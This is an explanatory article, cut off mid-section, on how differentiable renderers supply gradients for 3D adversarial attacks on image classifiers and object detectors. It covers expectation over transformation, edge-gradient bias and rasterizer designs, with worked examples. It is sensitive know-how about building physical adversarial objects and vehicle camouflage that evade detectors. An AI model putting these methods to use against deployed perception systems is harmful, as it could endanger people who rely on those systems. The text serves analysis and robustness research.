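# Differentiable renderers and their gradients in adversarial 3D optimization

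## What does the renderer do in a 3D adversarial attack?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model misreads it while a person still sees what it is. The best-known kind adds faint noise to the pixels of a photograph. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong answer, which is harder to achieve. *MeshAdv* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2018) points out that a pixel attacker has to reach the image after the camera has taken it, so a defender can stop the attack by securing the camera. A 3D adversarial attack changes the scene in front of the camera instead of the image, by altering an object's colours, shape or pose, or the light.

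Attackers usually work on a virtual copy of the scene and draw it with a renderer, a program that turns a 3D description into an image. A differentiable renderer also returns exact or approximate derivatives of that image with respect to the scene parameters, the numbers that describe the scene. Approximate mesh rasterizers, such as Neural Mesh Renderer, Soft Rasterizer and PyTorch3D, simplify lighting and run faster than physically based path tracers, such as redner and Mitsuba, which simulate light in more detail. Recent attacks use both types. *Tex3D* (2026), an attack on models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, gets its gradients from the rasterizer Nvdiffrast, while *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) uses Mitsuba 3 to optimize textures against object detectors.

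### From scene parameters to loss

The survey *Differentiable Rendering* (Kato, Beker and colleagues, 2020) writes the renderer as a function of shape, camera, material and lighting. Let $p$ be the scene parameters the attacker may change, with the others fixed. The renderer $R$ draws the image $I = R(p)$, the attacked model $f$ produces a prediction $f(I)$, and a loss $L$ measures how far that prediction is from what the attacker wants. *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) uses the probability of the correct class as the loss and minimizes it. Xiao and colleagues target a specific wrong class, so they use the cross-entropy towards that class. For shape attacks, they add a penalty when neighbouring vertices (the corners of the surface's triangles) move differently from each other, which keeps the surface smooth.

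To lower the loss, the attacker needs to know how it responds to each scene parameter. The chain rule splits that into two factors:

$$\frac{dL}{dp} = \frac{dL}{dI}\,\frac{dI}{dp}$$

An attacker who has the attacked model's weights can use ordinary backpropagation to compute $dL/dI$, the effect of each pixel on the loss. The renderer supplies $dI/dp$, the effect of each scene parameter on each pixel. The attacker multiplies the two to get $dL/dp$, moves $p$ a small step in the opposite direction, renders again and repeats.

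The second factor can be very large. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, and a mesh with 1,000 vertices has 3,000 coordinates, so the full table of derivatives would have about 450 million entries. Software avoids building this table by passing $dL/dI$ backwards through the renderer's operations, which directly gives the 3,000 derivatives the attack needs. Because the attacker sees only the product, it is easy to miss an error in the renderer's factor, which can make the step point the wrong way even when $dL/dI$ is exact.

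In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) split the renderer's factor further for shape attacks. Vertex positions $V$ determine the face normals $N$, which determine the shading, so the gradient becomes $(dL/dI)(dI/dN)(dN/dV)$. This chain accounts only for shading, not for edges that move across pixels.

Three terms for gradients recur in this literature. An analytic gradient comes from differentiating the renderer's formulas, exactly or with approximations. A finite difference is measured by rendering with one parameter nudged up, rendering again with it nudged down, and dividing the change in loss by the distance between the two settings. A zero-order estimate is any gradient estimate built only from loss values at nearby scene parameters. Finite differences of the loss are the simplest case.

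Zeng and colleagues needed finite differences because they also attacked through Blender, a graphics program that gave them no derivatives. For the $d$-th parameter they computed

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_d} \approx \frac{L(p + \delta e_d) - L(p - \delta e_d)}{2\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the nudge and $e_d$ is a vector with a 1 in position $d$ and zeros elsewhere. Their scenes for object classification had 14 adjustable numbers for light, colour, position and rotation, so a full gradient took 28 renders. The same recipe on a 256 by 256 colour texture would take 393,216. Other zero-order schemes save renders by perturbing many parameters at once, at the price of noise.

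### Averaging over viewpoints

An object that fools a model from one camera position often stops doing so when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimizes the average loss over many conditions:

$$\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\,L(f(R(p;t)))\,\big]$$

$t$ is one random draw of viewpoint, lighting and background, and $T$ is the distribution the attacker chooses to draw from. Their version maximizes the log-probability of a target class minus a penalty for visible colour change between the altered and the original object.

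Nobody can compute that average exactly, so each optimization step draws a batch of conditions and averages their gradients. Each condition needs an image and a backward pass through the model and the renderer. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40. To save computation, they reused up to 80% of each batch, leaving at least 8 new poses per step. At that rate, 1,000 steps require at least 8,000 new renders and 40,000 gradients through the model. The random choice of views also makes the gradient vary from step to step, even if the renderer adds no noise.

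An attack optimized over fewer views succeeds less often from unseen views. When Xiao and colleagues optimized a shape over 5 views spread across 60 degrees of azimuth, the targeted attack succeeded in 28% of unseen views from the same range. With 15 views, it succeeded in 48%. Over a range of only 15 degrees, it succeeded in 67% with 5 views and 79% with 15.

Athalye and colleagues used a renderer in which, with pose and lighting fixed, each pixel is a weighted sum of texture colours plus a constant. The rendered image is then $I = Mx + b$, where $x$ is the texture, and its derivative with respect to $x$ is the matrix $M$. They obtained $M$ by modifying a standard renderer to output which part of the texture each pixel showed. The formula is no longer exact if light bounces from one textured surface to another, because texture colours then multiply one another.

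### How a rasterizer and a path tracer draw the scene

A rasterizer starts from the triangles. In outline, following Kato and colleagues, it works like this:

1. Project the corners of every triangle onto the image plane.
2. For each pixel, find the triangles that cover it.
3. Keep the triangle nearest to the camera.
4. Work out where in that triangle the pixel falls, and blend the colours and surface directions stored at its three corners accordingly.
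5. Apply a reflection formula to the blended values and the lights to get the pixel's colour.

Steps 1, 4 and 5 are smooth arithmetic and easy to differentiate. Step 3 is a discrete choice between triangles, which has no useful derivative. In the basic version, the colour at step 5 depends only on one surface point and the lights.

Real light is less tidy, and the rendering equation, which James Kajiya published in 1986, describes what step 5 approximates. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, with $x$ for the surface point:

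$$u_o(x,\omega_o) = u_e(x,\omega_o) + \int_{S^2} f_r(x,\omega_i,\omega_o)\,u_i(x,\omega_i)\,(\omega_i \cdot n)\,d\omega_i$$

- $u_o(x,\omega_o)$ is the light that leaves point $x$ in the outgoing direction $\omega_o$, for instance towards the camera.
- $u_e(x,\omega_o)$ is the light that the surface emits itself, which is zero unless it is a lamp.
- $S^2$ is the sphere of all directions, and $d\omega_i$ is a tiny patch of it around the incoming direction $\omega_i$.
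- $f_r(x,\omega_i,\omega_o)$ describes the material: how strongly it reflects light from $\omega_i$ towards $\omega_o$.
- $u_i(x,\omega_i)$ is the light that arrives at $x$ from direction $\omega_i$.
- $n$ is the surface normal, a unit vector perpendicular to the surface, and $\omega_i \cdot n$ is the cosine that makes slanting light count for less. For an opaque surface, only directions above the surface contribute.

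The equation is hard to solve because of $u_i$. Light arriving at one point has left some other point, so the unknown quantity appears on both sides. According to the textbook *Physically Based Rendering* (section *13.1 The Light Transport Equation*), an exact solution is impossible in all but very simple scenes.

A direct-light rasterizer gets round this by cutting terms. Liu and colleagues cut nearly everything, and their list is a good guide to what can go missing:

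- **Bounced light.** Only light straight from a source counts, so a red wall casts no red tint on a white car, and a shiny car does not reflect the street.
- **Shadows.** Light reaches a point even when another object stands in the way, unless the programmer adds a separate shadow technique.
- **Gloss.** The material function $f_r$ shrinks to a single colour per point, the same from every angle, so highlights vanish.
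- **Nearby lights.** The arriving light no longer depends on $x$, as if every lamp were as far away as the sun.

Because the renderer shades each point in isolation, it leaves out bounced light and shadows. Liu and colleagues also chose to leave out highlights and lamps near the object, which kept their derivatives simple and fast to compute. Other rasterizers include highlights, for example by using the Phong reflection formula, or allow nearby lamps.

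A path tracer keeps the integral and estimates it by random sampling. It sends a ray from the camera through a pixel and finds the first surface the ray meets. From there it follows a ray in a random direction to the next surface, and repeats this until the path reaches a light or the program ends it. The light carried along the path, weighted by the materials, the cosines and the probability of the random choices, is one sample of the pixel's colour. The renderer averages many such samples. With too few samples the image looks grainy, and halving the grain takes four times as many. According to *13.2 Path Tracing*, in the same textbook, high-quality results may need hundreds or thousands of samples per pixel. At 500 samples per pixel, a 224 by 224 image takes about 25 million paths, and the 8 new views in each EOT step take about 200 million, not counting the gradient computation.

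### Three measures of success

Papers report a "success rate" for at least three different tests, so the numbers are not directly comparable. The easiest test uses the same renderer to optimize the object and to render the finished result. Xiao and colleagues reached 98.6% to 100% on this test in targeted attacks on DenseNet and Inception-v3, two image classifiers from the mid-2010s. They used Neural Mesh Renderer with fixed cameras and lights.

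Cross-renderer transfer is measured by rendering the same object with a different renderer. Xiao and colleagues rendered their altered shapes in Mitsuba with the same camera and light settings, and untargeted attacks succeeded on average 59.8% of the time on DenseNet and 60.9% on Inception-v3. Comparing these figures with the earlier success rate of nearly 100% understates the drop, because the earlier rate was for targeted attacks, which are harder. Their targeted attacks barely transferred. *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (2020), which studied agents that move through virtual rooms to answer questions, also found its attack weaker in a second renderer than in the one used to produce it.

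The third test uses real objects and a real camera. Athalye and colleagues first optimized 200 textures against Inception-v3, and on average the model predicted the target class in 83.4% of random rendered poses. They then added camera noise, lighting changes and printing errors to the distribution $T$ and 3D-printed two objects, a turtle and a baseball. The model classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and the baseball as an espresso in 59 of 100. This shows that such attacks can survive printing, but two objects are too few to estimate how often they do.

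All three measures need a control. Papers often count the frames in which a detector misses the altered object, but Phute and colleagues object that this assumes the detector would have found the unaltered one. It missed the unaltered object in 14 of the 100 configurations they sampled. They therefore report the detector's average precision, which stays meaningful when detection is imperfect even without an attack. Any change of renderer calls for the same caution, because a darker or foggier image can hide a car without an attack. Measured by average precision, the three published vehicle camouflages they tested (CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA) all became less effective under varied weather and moving cameras.

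### What attackers change

*RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey at the IJCAI conference, reviews 28 works and classes 24 of them as attacks. Fifteen works changed texture, 7 geometry, 5 pose, 2 illumination and 1 sensors. These counts add up to 30, so some works appear more than once. The counts are also somewhat rough, since the attack papers include two general ones from 2016 that predate this line of work. The survey also lists Zeng and colleagues as using PyTorch3D, a library from 2020, but their 2017 paper describes a different renderer.

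Still, the imbalance matters when comparing renderers, because repainting a surface moves no edges and so a texture attack never needs the derivative that is hardest for renderers to compute. A simple rasterizer's success at painting camouflage on a car is therefore almost no evidence that it can guide changes in shape or pose, which do move edges. Texture attacks do test a renderer's light transport, because the paint has to work under whatever light falls on it.

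Path tracers should be most useful for attacks that change the lighting, but only two works tried such attacks. Hull and colleagues attribute this to a lack of tools for controlling light realistically across a whole scene. *UNDREAM* (2025), which links differentiable rendering to photorealistic simulation, similarly reports that Mitsuba and PyTorch3D do not support complex weather and often need manual scene configuration.

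Light may also be a harder thing to attack with. Zeng and colleagues compared several kinds of change on AlexNet and ResNet-34, classifiers from 2012 and 2015, through a differentiable renderer:

| What the attacker changed | Success on AlexNet | Success on ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels directly | 100.00% | 99.57% |
| Surface normals | 89.27% | 88.41% |
| Illumination | 29.61% | 14.16% |
| Material | 18.88% | 3.43% |
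| Normals, illumination and material together | 94.42% | 94.85% |

Part of the gap probably comes from the experiment's limit on pixel changes. Zeng and colleagues capped each pixel's change at 18 on the 0-to-255 scale. A change in lighting alters many pixels at once, so it reaches that limit sooner than a change the attacker can make pixel by pixel.

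## Why does ordinary differentiation miss a moving edge?

A path tracer, like a rasterizer, has to choose the nearest surface, and it does so for every ray it follows. Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule to every arithmetic step of a program, but here it covers only the colour calculation that comes after this choice. When an object's outline moves across a pixel, the choice changes in part of that pixel, and the gradient omits the resulting change in colour.

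### The two parts of a pixel's derivative

A pixel's colour is an average over the small square of the image it covers. In *Differentiable Visual Computing*, the thesis that describes the method behind redner, Li (2019) therefore writes the colour as an integral and asks how it changes with a scene parameter.

The one-dimensional case already contains the difficulty. Let the pixel be the interval from 0 to 1, with an edge at position $s(p)$ that depends on the scene parameter $p$. A foreground of colour $f(x,p)$ lies to the left of the edge and a background of colour $g(x,p)$ to the right:

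$$I(p) = \int_0^{s(p)} f(x,p)\,dx + \int_{s(p)}^{1} g(x,p)\,dx$$

Now increase $p$ by a small amount $\delta$. The colours on both sides drift a little, at the rates $\partial f/\partial p$ and $\partial g/\partial p$. The edge also moves, by about $s'(p)\,\delta$, and a strip of that width switches from background to foreground. Adding the two effects, dividing by $\delta$ and letting $\delta$ shrink gives the Leibniz rule:

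$$\frac{dI}{dp} = \underbrace{\int_0^{s} \frac{\partial f}{\partial p}\,dx + \int_{s}^{1} \frac{\partial g}{\partial p}\,dx}_{\text{interior term}} \;+\; \underbrace{s'(p)\,\big[f(s,p) - g(s,p)\big]}_{\text{boundary term}}$$

The interior term sums the shading changes within each visible region. The boundary term is the speed of the edge times the jump in colour across it.

In two dimensions the edge is a line, and the Reynolds transport theorem, a result from fluid mechanics, replaces the Leibniz rule. Write $f$ for the colour at each point of the pixel $A$, whichever surface is visible there, and $E$ for all the edges inside the pixel:

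$$\frac{dI}{dp} = \iint_A \frac{\partial f}{\partial p}\,dA + \int_{E} (v \cdot n)\,(f_- - f_+)\,ds$$

Here $v$ is the velocity of a point on the edge as $p$ changes, and $n$ is a unit vector perpendicular to the edge, pointing from the side with colour $f_-$ to the side with colour $f_+$. Only motion along $n$ contributes, because an edge that slides along its own length uncovers nothing. An edge between two equal colours also contributes nothing. For a triangle mesh, as Li observes, all the jumps lie on triangle edges, and if the shading is smooth across neighbouring triangles, they lie only on silhouette edges.

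A renderer usually cannot solve the integral, so it averages the colour at a number of sample points. Automatic differentiation then differentiates each sample while holding its position fixed. At a fixed position, the switch from background to foreground is a step, with zero derivative before and after the edge passes. The edge's contribution to the derivative is a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike that a random sample has zero probability of hitting. The average of the sample derivatives therefore converges to the interior term alone. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Approach to Differentiable Rendering of SDFs*, trace the error to naive automatic differentiation's assumption that the derivative of an integral equals the integral of the derivative, which is false when edges move. They consider the resulting derivatives generally too biased to use.

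### One pixel, worked in full

Let a foreground of colour $0.9 - 0.1t$ fill the pixel from 0 to $t$, and let a background of constant colour 0.2 fill the rest. As $t$ grows, the foreground covers more of the pixel and darkens slightly, as a surface might when it turns away from the light. The pixel's colour is

$$I(t) = t\,(0.9 - 0.1t) + 0.2\,(1 - t) = 0.2 + 0.7t - 0.1t^2$$

At $t = 0.5$ the foreground colour is 0.85 and the pixel's colour is 0.525. The parts of the derivative are:

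- Interior term: the foreground darkens at a rate of 0.1 over half the pixel, and the background does not change, so the term is $0.5 \times (-0.1) = -0.05$.
- Boundary term: the edge moves at speed 1 and the jump in colour is $0.85 - 0.2$, so the term is $0.65$.
- True derivative: $-0.05 + 0.65 = 0.60$, which matches $0.7 - 0.2t$ from the formula above.

Sampling the pixel at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 gives two values of 0.85 and two of 0.2, which average to 0.525, exactly the right colour. The derivatives at those samples are $-0.1$, $-0.1$, 0 and 0, which average to $-0.05$, so the gradient has the wrong sign. An attacker who wants a brighter pixel would therefore reduce $t$, say to 0.4, but the pixel would darken from 0.525 to 0.464. *Understanding Automatic Differentiation Pitfalls* (2023) warns more generally that a discretized model can approximate a continuous system well while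 its derivatives are vastly different.

The gradient's sign does not always flip. If the foreground kept a constant colour, the interior term would be zero and the attacker would get no direction. *Differentiable Voxelization of Surface Representations* (2026), which converts surfaces into grids of small cells, must handle this case because the quantity it integrates is constant on each side of the surface. *Differentiable Integer Linear Programming is not Differentiable* (2026) gives a milder example, a function that equals $x$ when a random number between 0 and 1 falls below $x$, and zero otherwise. Its average is $x^2$, with derivative $2x$, but the sample derivatives average to $x$, so the gradient has the right direction but half the correct size.

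In a mesh, the attacker moves vertices rather than whole edges. Suppose the edge in the example is a vertical line across a square pixel, and only its top end moves to the right. The foreground gains a thin triangle with half the area of the strip it would gain if the whole edge moved, so the boundary term halves to 0.325. The chain rule then converts gradients with respect to the projected vertices into gradients with respect to the 3D vertices or the camera.

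### Edges in shadows and reflections

Moving edges can affect a pixel even when the camera doesn't view them directly. Suppose a patch of floor fills a pixel, and a lamp lights it to a brightness of 0.8. If an object outside the picture hides a fraction $s$ of the lamp, the brightness is roughly $0.8(1 - s)$ and its derivative with respect to $s$ is $-0.8$. A renderer that corrects its gradient only at silhouettes in the image returns zero, because no silhouette crosses the pixel.

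The missing edge belongs to the view from the floor. Zeng, Cai and Zhao (2025), in *A Survey on Physics-based Differentiable Rendering*, use the same situation, an object moving in front of a light, to introduce the boundary term for the rendering equation. Let $h$ stand for everything under that equation's integral: the arriving light, the material function and the cosine. Then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p}\int_{S^2} h\,d\omega_i = \int_{S^2} \frac{\partial h}{\partial p}\,d\omega_i + \int_{\Delta S^2} V\,\Delta h\,d\ell$$

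where $\Delta S^2$ is the set of edges as they appear from the shaded point, $\Delta h$ is the jump across an edge, $V$ is the speed of the edge perpendicular to itself, and $d\ell$ is a small length of edge. The structure is the same as for the pixel, with directions in place of image positions.

These edges are harder to handle than silhouettes in the image for two reasons. First, each shaded point has its own view of the scene and therefore its own set of edges, and light that bounces several times meets a new set at each bounce. Second, $V$ is inversely proportional to the distance between the shaded point and the occluding edge, as Wang and colleagues derive. An object 10 centimetres above a table sweeps across the table's view of the lamp ten times as fast as one moving at the same speed a metre above it.

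When a large lamp casts a soft shadow, the image changes smoothly as the object moves. The individual samples still change abruptly, because each ray either reaches the lamp or hits the object. Automatic differentiation may therefore fail even when the image changes smoothly.

Mirrors add edges in a similar way. A pixel may show only a shop window while the reflected outline of a car runs through it. Projecting the car's triangles directly onto the image, the usual way to find silhouettes, misplaces that outline or misses it. Li's method handles shadows and reflections but not perfect mirrors or point lights, which it approximates with very glossy surfaces and small area lights.

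### Which scene parameters move edges

| Scene parameter | Moves silhouettes in the image? | Moves shadow edges? |
|---|---|---|
| Texture colour | No | No |
| Light intensity | No | No |
| Vertex position | Yes, for vertices on the outline | Yes, if they shape the shadow |
| Object pose | Yes | Yes |
| Camera pose | Yes | Across the image, but not on the ground |
| Light position | Only if the lamp itself is in view | Yes |
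| Shape of an occluder | Yes, if it is in view | Yes |

The one-pixel example shows why ordinary differentiation works for texture colour. If $t$ stays at 0.5 and we differentiate with respect to the background's colour, the true derivative is 0.5, since the background fills half the pixel. The four samples have derivatives 0, 0, 1 and 1, which also average to 0.5. They agree because changing the colour doesn't move the edge. *ADEV* (2022), a method for differentiating programs that draw random samples, likewise treats a jump as harmful if it appears as the parameter varies, but not if it appears only as the random sample varies.

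Mitsuba 3's documentation marks the distinction with a flag, which its *Plugin reference* defines as identifying parameters that introduce discontinuities and so need special treatment. In *Shapes*, vertex positions carry the flag but texture coordinates do not. In *Sensors*, the pose and field of view of the standard perspective camera carry it. In the list of light sources, the brightness of an area light does not. Shading normals are also flagged, probably because tilting one shifts what a mirror-like surface reflects, even though it moves no triangle.

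Vertices in the middle of a smoothly shaded surface are a partial exception among shape parameters. Moving one slightly changes the shading around it but not the outline, so the interior term accounts for most of the derivative. The shading-only chain that Liu and colleagues used for shape attacks computes only this term.

### Bias and variance

Gradient bias is the average of a gradient estimate minus the true derivative. More samples do not remove it, although they do reduce gradient variance, which is the random scatter of the estimate. In the one-pixel example, the bias of automatic differentiation is $-0.05 - 0.60 = -0.65$, which is the boundary term with its sign reversed.

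Finite differences have the opposite weakness. Nudge $t$ up and down by 0.01 and use the same random sample positions for both renders. Only samples between 0.49 and 0.51 register the moving edge, and each of those changes the estimate a great deal. The table gives the average and the standard error, a measure of the typical scatter, for samples placed at random in the pixel:

| Samples | Automatic differentiation | Finite differences |
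|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.05 ± 0.005 | 0.60 ± 0.46 |
| 10,000 | −0.05 ± 0.0005 | 0.60 ± 0.046 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.05 ± 0.00005 | 0.60 ± 0.0046 |

With 100 samples, about 13% of runs put no sample in the narrow strip, and finite differences then give a negative answer too. Fries (2018), in *Stochastic Algorithmic Differentiation of (Expectations of) Discontinuous Functions (Indicator Functions)*, describes this high sampling error as a known property of finite differences whenever the integrand jumps. Taking more samples reduces that error, but it only makes the estimates from automatic differentiation cluster more tightly around the wrong value. Their low scatter can make automatic differentiation look more reliable than finite differences, and a user who checks a gradient by rendering again with more samples will not find the fault.

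Averaging over viewpoints, as in EOT, does not remove the bias either, because the bias of the averaged gradient is the average of the biases in the individual views. Errors of opposite sign may partly cancel, but they are not guaranteed to.

A small bias can be worth accepting in exchange for low variance. Wang and colleagues deliberately replace the exact edge with a thin band around it, which introduces some bias but keeps the variance low, and they report that their shape reconstructions still converged. The band approximates the boundary term that plain automatic differentiation drops.

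Bias can also enter through the interior term, not just the boundary term. Worchel, Finnendahl and Alexa (2025), in *Radiative Backpropagation with Non-Static Geometry*, found errors in the interior term of Mitsuba 3, version 3.6.4. Its radiative-backpropagation methods, which avoid storing the whole calculation, left out how the light arriving at a surface changes when the surface moves. In one test, a plain slab moved away from the camera while a patterned lamp lit it. Finite differences gave a clearly nonzero derivative, but Mitsuba's methods gave zero. In other scenes, the methods gave a derivative with the wrong sign. Worchel and colleagues advise researchers to recheck results that depended on these methods, and they note that redner does not have this fault.

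They also tried to recover a teapot's position and orientation from a single image. Mitsuba's method, which treats edges specially, often failed to converge in the time allowed. Their corrected interior term converged every time without special treatment of edges. The outline's motion still matters, but the corrected method samples points that move with the object, so its interior term includes part of that motion. In the one-pixel example, samples attached to the foreground would give a derivative of 0.80, because they include the foreground's growing width as well as its darkening. The boundary term would then supply only the $-0.20$ for the background that the foreground newly covers.

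## How do approximate mesh rasterizers obtain a gradient?

A basic rasterizer samples each pixel only at its centre, which gives a sharp image but no gradient from moving edges. Some differentiable rasterizers keep this sharp image and use a special rule for the backward pass, which carries derivatives from the image back to the scene. Others make the image's colours vary smoothly as edges move, then differentiate it in the ordinary way.

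A row of pixels makes the methods easier to compare. Pixel A shows a foreground of colour 0.85, and pixel B, just to its right, shows a background of colour 0.2. The vertical edge between them moves to the right. If each pixel's colour were an average over its area, moving the edge one pixel would change B from 0.2 to 0.85, so the correct derivative for the row as a whole is 0.65 per pixel of movement.

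### OpenDR: filtering the finished image

Loper and Black's OpenDR (2014) computes its gradient from the finished image and a record of which triangle each pixel shows. This is possible because when a surface moves right, its image moves with it, so each pixel takes on the colour that was just to its left. According to *Rasterized Edge Gradients* (Pidhorskyi, Simon and colleagues, 2024), OpenDR finds the discontinuities after rasterization and approximates the derivative there with image filters such as the Sobel filter. A simple filter takes half the difference between a pixel's right and left neighbours. For both A and B that gives (0.2 − 0.85)/2 = −0.325, so each pixel brightens by 0.325 per pixel of movement, which adds up to the correct total of 0.65.

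OpenDR's filter uses only the rendered colours, with no information about what produced them. Laine, Hellsten and colleagues (2020), in *Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering*, point out that OpenDR treats all shading as if it were fixed to the surface. If a flat, glossy panel slides within its own plane, the highlight stays where it is because the lamp and camera have not moved, but OpenDR wrongly computes the gradient as if the highlight moved with the panel. Laine and colleagues add that OpenDR gives no derivatives with respect to textures, which rules it out for the most common kind of 3D attack.

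### Neural Mesh Renderer: a ramp in the backward pass

Neural Mesh Renderer also displays the image of an ordinary rasterizer. For the backward pass, Kato, Ushiku and Harada (2017), in *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer*, consider one pixel and the horizontal position $x$ of one vertex, currently at $x_0$. If the vertex moves far enough, to $x_1$, an edge of its triangle reaches the pixel's centre and the colour jumps. Call the distance $\Delta x = x_1 - x_0$ and the jump $\Delta I$. The method replaces the jump with a straight ramp from $x_0$ to $x_1$ and uses the ramp's slope as the derivative, subject to one condition. With $g = dL/dI$ for the effect of this pixel on the loss, the rule is

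$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial x} = \begin{cases} \Delta I / \Delta x & \text{if } g\,\Delta I < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The method keeps the slope only if the colour change would lower the loss. A pixel inside the triangle has two ramps, because the triangle can uncover it by moving left or right. The method tests each ramp separately and adds the slopes that pass. The same rule applies to vertical movement. The gradient is zero if no horizontal or vertical movement of the vertex would bring the triangle over the pixel, or if another surface hides the point where the edge would cross.

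If $x$ is the position of the whole edge in the row of pixels, a background pixel whose centre is 5 pixels from the edge gets a slope of 0.65/5 = 0.13, and one whose centre is half a pixel away gets 0.65/0.5 = 1.3.

These slopes are not derivatives of the displayed image, because the displayed colour is a step with zero derivative on both sides of the jump. They are also not derivatives of a smoother image that the renderer could have displayed. The ramp always starts at the vertex's current position, so every step of the attack creates a new ramp, and the slope grows as the edge approaches the pixel. A single colour function with that slope everywhere would have to rise without limit just before the edge reached the pixel. The rule also depends on the loss. Reversing the loss's sign changes the slope from 0.13 to 0, although the scene and the image are the same.

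The condition can also make an attack move an edge in a direction that raises the loss. Suppose the loss would fall if B became darker ($g = 1$) or if F, a pixel 5 pixels from the edge, became brighter ($g = -1$), and no other pixel matters. Moving the edge to the right raises the loss by 0.65 when the edge passes B's centre, and F does not brighten until the edge has travelled 5 pixels. But the rule discards B, because covering it would raise the loss, and keeps F, which contributes −0.13 to the gradient. The attacker therefore moves the edge to the right.

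The invented slope's long reach is useful, though, when the edge is far from every pixel that matters, because the exact derivative is then zero and gives the optimizer no direction. With this gradient, Kato and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct 3D shapes from single images, using only silhouettes as training targets. The network's shapes overlapped the true ones by 0.60 on average, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.57 for an earlier method based on voxels (small cubes), according to the later Soft Rasterizer paper.

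Kato and colleagues shade a surface by multiplying its colour by $l_a + l_d\,(n_d \cdot n)$, where $l_a$ is the strength of the ambient light, $l_d$ and $n_d$ are the strength and direction of one distant light, and $n$ is the surface normal. This formula can be differentiated in the ordinary way, so an attacker can also optimize the light's strength and direction. The model does not include shadows or highlights.

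### Soft Rasterizer: blurring the image itself

Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Soft Rasterizer*, objected to pairing a sharp forward image with an invented backward rule, because the mismatch could make optimization behave unpredictably. Their renderer produces a blurred image and differentiates that. Each triangle covers each pixel to a degree between 0 and 1:

$$D = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{s\,d^2}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

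Here $d$ is the distance from the pixel to the triangle's nearest edge, $s$ is +1 inside the triangle and −1 outside, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the blur. Coverage is 0.5 on the edge and approaches 1 inside and 0 outside. As $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero, the triangle's edges become sharp again.

The gradient depends on the slope of this curve:

$$\frac{dD}{dd} = s\,D\,(1 - D)\,\frac{2d}{\sigma}$$

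For a pixel at $d = 0.01$ inside the edge, the default $\sigma = 10^{-4}$ gives $d^2/\sigma = 1$. Coverage is 0.731, and its slope with respect to $d$ is $0.731 \times 0.269 \times 200$, or about 39. With $\sigma = 10^{-5}$, $d^2/\sigma$ is 10, coverage is 0.99995 and the slope is about 0.09. The image is sharper, but the gradient at that pixel is more than 400 times smaller.

The table repeats the calculation for other distances, also given in pixels for an image 256 pixels wide with coordinates from −1 to 1.

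| Blur width $\sigma$ | $d = 0.01$ (1.3 pixels) | $d = 0.03$ (3.8 pixels) | $d = 0.1$ (12.8 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | coverage 0.525, slope 5.0 | coverage 0.711, slope 12 | coverage 0.99995, slope 0.009 |
| $10^{-4}$ | coverage 0.731, slope 39 | coverage 0.9999, slope 0.07 | coverage 1, slope 0 |
| $10^{-5}$ | coverage 0.99995, slope 0.09 | coverage 1, slope 0 | coverage 1, slope 0 |

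To get a useful gradient 4 pixels from the edge, the attacker needs a surface that is about 30% transparent there. At the default setting, a pixel's influence is negligible beyond a few pixels. Liu and colleagues stress that a pixel can influence distant vertices, which is formally true because the sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1. The formula squares the distance, so the slope is zero exactly on the edge and largest near $d = \sqrt{\sigma}$. The right $\sigma$ also depends on the resolution. A distance of 0.01 is a third of a pixel in the 64-pixel images that Liu and colleagues used for shape reconstruction, but about 5 pixels in an image 1,024 pixels wide.

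A pixel can lie under several triangles, so the renderer must also blend their colours. If triangle $j$ has colour $C_j$, coverage $D_j$ and a nearness $z_j$ that runs from 0 at the far limit of the scene to 1 at the near limit, then

$$I = \sum_j w_j C_j + w_b C_b, \qquad w_j = \frac{D_j\,e^{z_j/\gamma}}{\sum_k D_k\,e^{z_k/\gamma} + e^{\varepsilon/\gamma}}$$

$C_b$ is the background colour, $w_b$ is the remaining weight, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that gives the background some weight. The parameter $\gamma$ controls how strongly the nearest triangle dominates. If two triangles both fully cover a pixel and differ in nearness by 0.001 (10 centimetres in a scene that runs from 1 to 100 metres), the nearer one has a weight of 0.99995 at the default $\gamma = 10^{-4}$. At $\gamma = 0.01$, its weight is only 0.525, so the triangle behind it contributes almost as much to the pixel's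 colour.

That transparency gives hidden surfaces a gradient. In one test, Liu and colleagues fitted a human body model to a picture, starting from a pose that completely hid the right hand. Soft Rasterizer moved the hand to the right place within 320 steps, but Neural Mesh Renderer could not. Laine and colleagues argue instead that a surface with no effect on the image should get a zero gradient. Zero is the correct derivative of the sharp image, but it doesn't help an attacker who must turn an object a long way to bring a hidden side into view.

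Blur can also help an optimizer get past poor local solutions. Liu and colleagues tried to recover the rotation of a coloured cube from 100 random starting points. With $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ fixed, the average error was 83 degrees, compared with 93 for Neural Mesh Renderer and 126 for a random guess. Starting with a strong blur and lowering $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ in five steps reduced the error to 64 degrees, compared with 81 for Neural Mesh Renderer using images at five resolutions. An average error of 64 degrees still means that many runs ended far from the right pose.

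### PyTorch3D: which settings remove the outline's gradient

*Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D* (Ravi, Reizenstein and colleagues, 2020) splits Soft Rasterizer's method into two replaceable parts. A rasterizer lists the nearest triangles at each pixel, with their depths and distances from the pixel. A shader then turns this list into a colour and an alpha value (the pixel's opacity).

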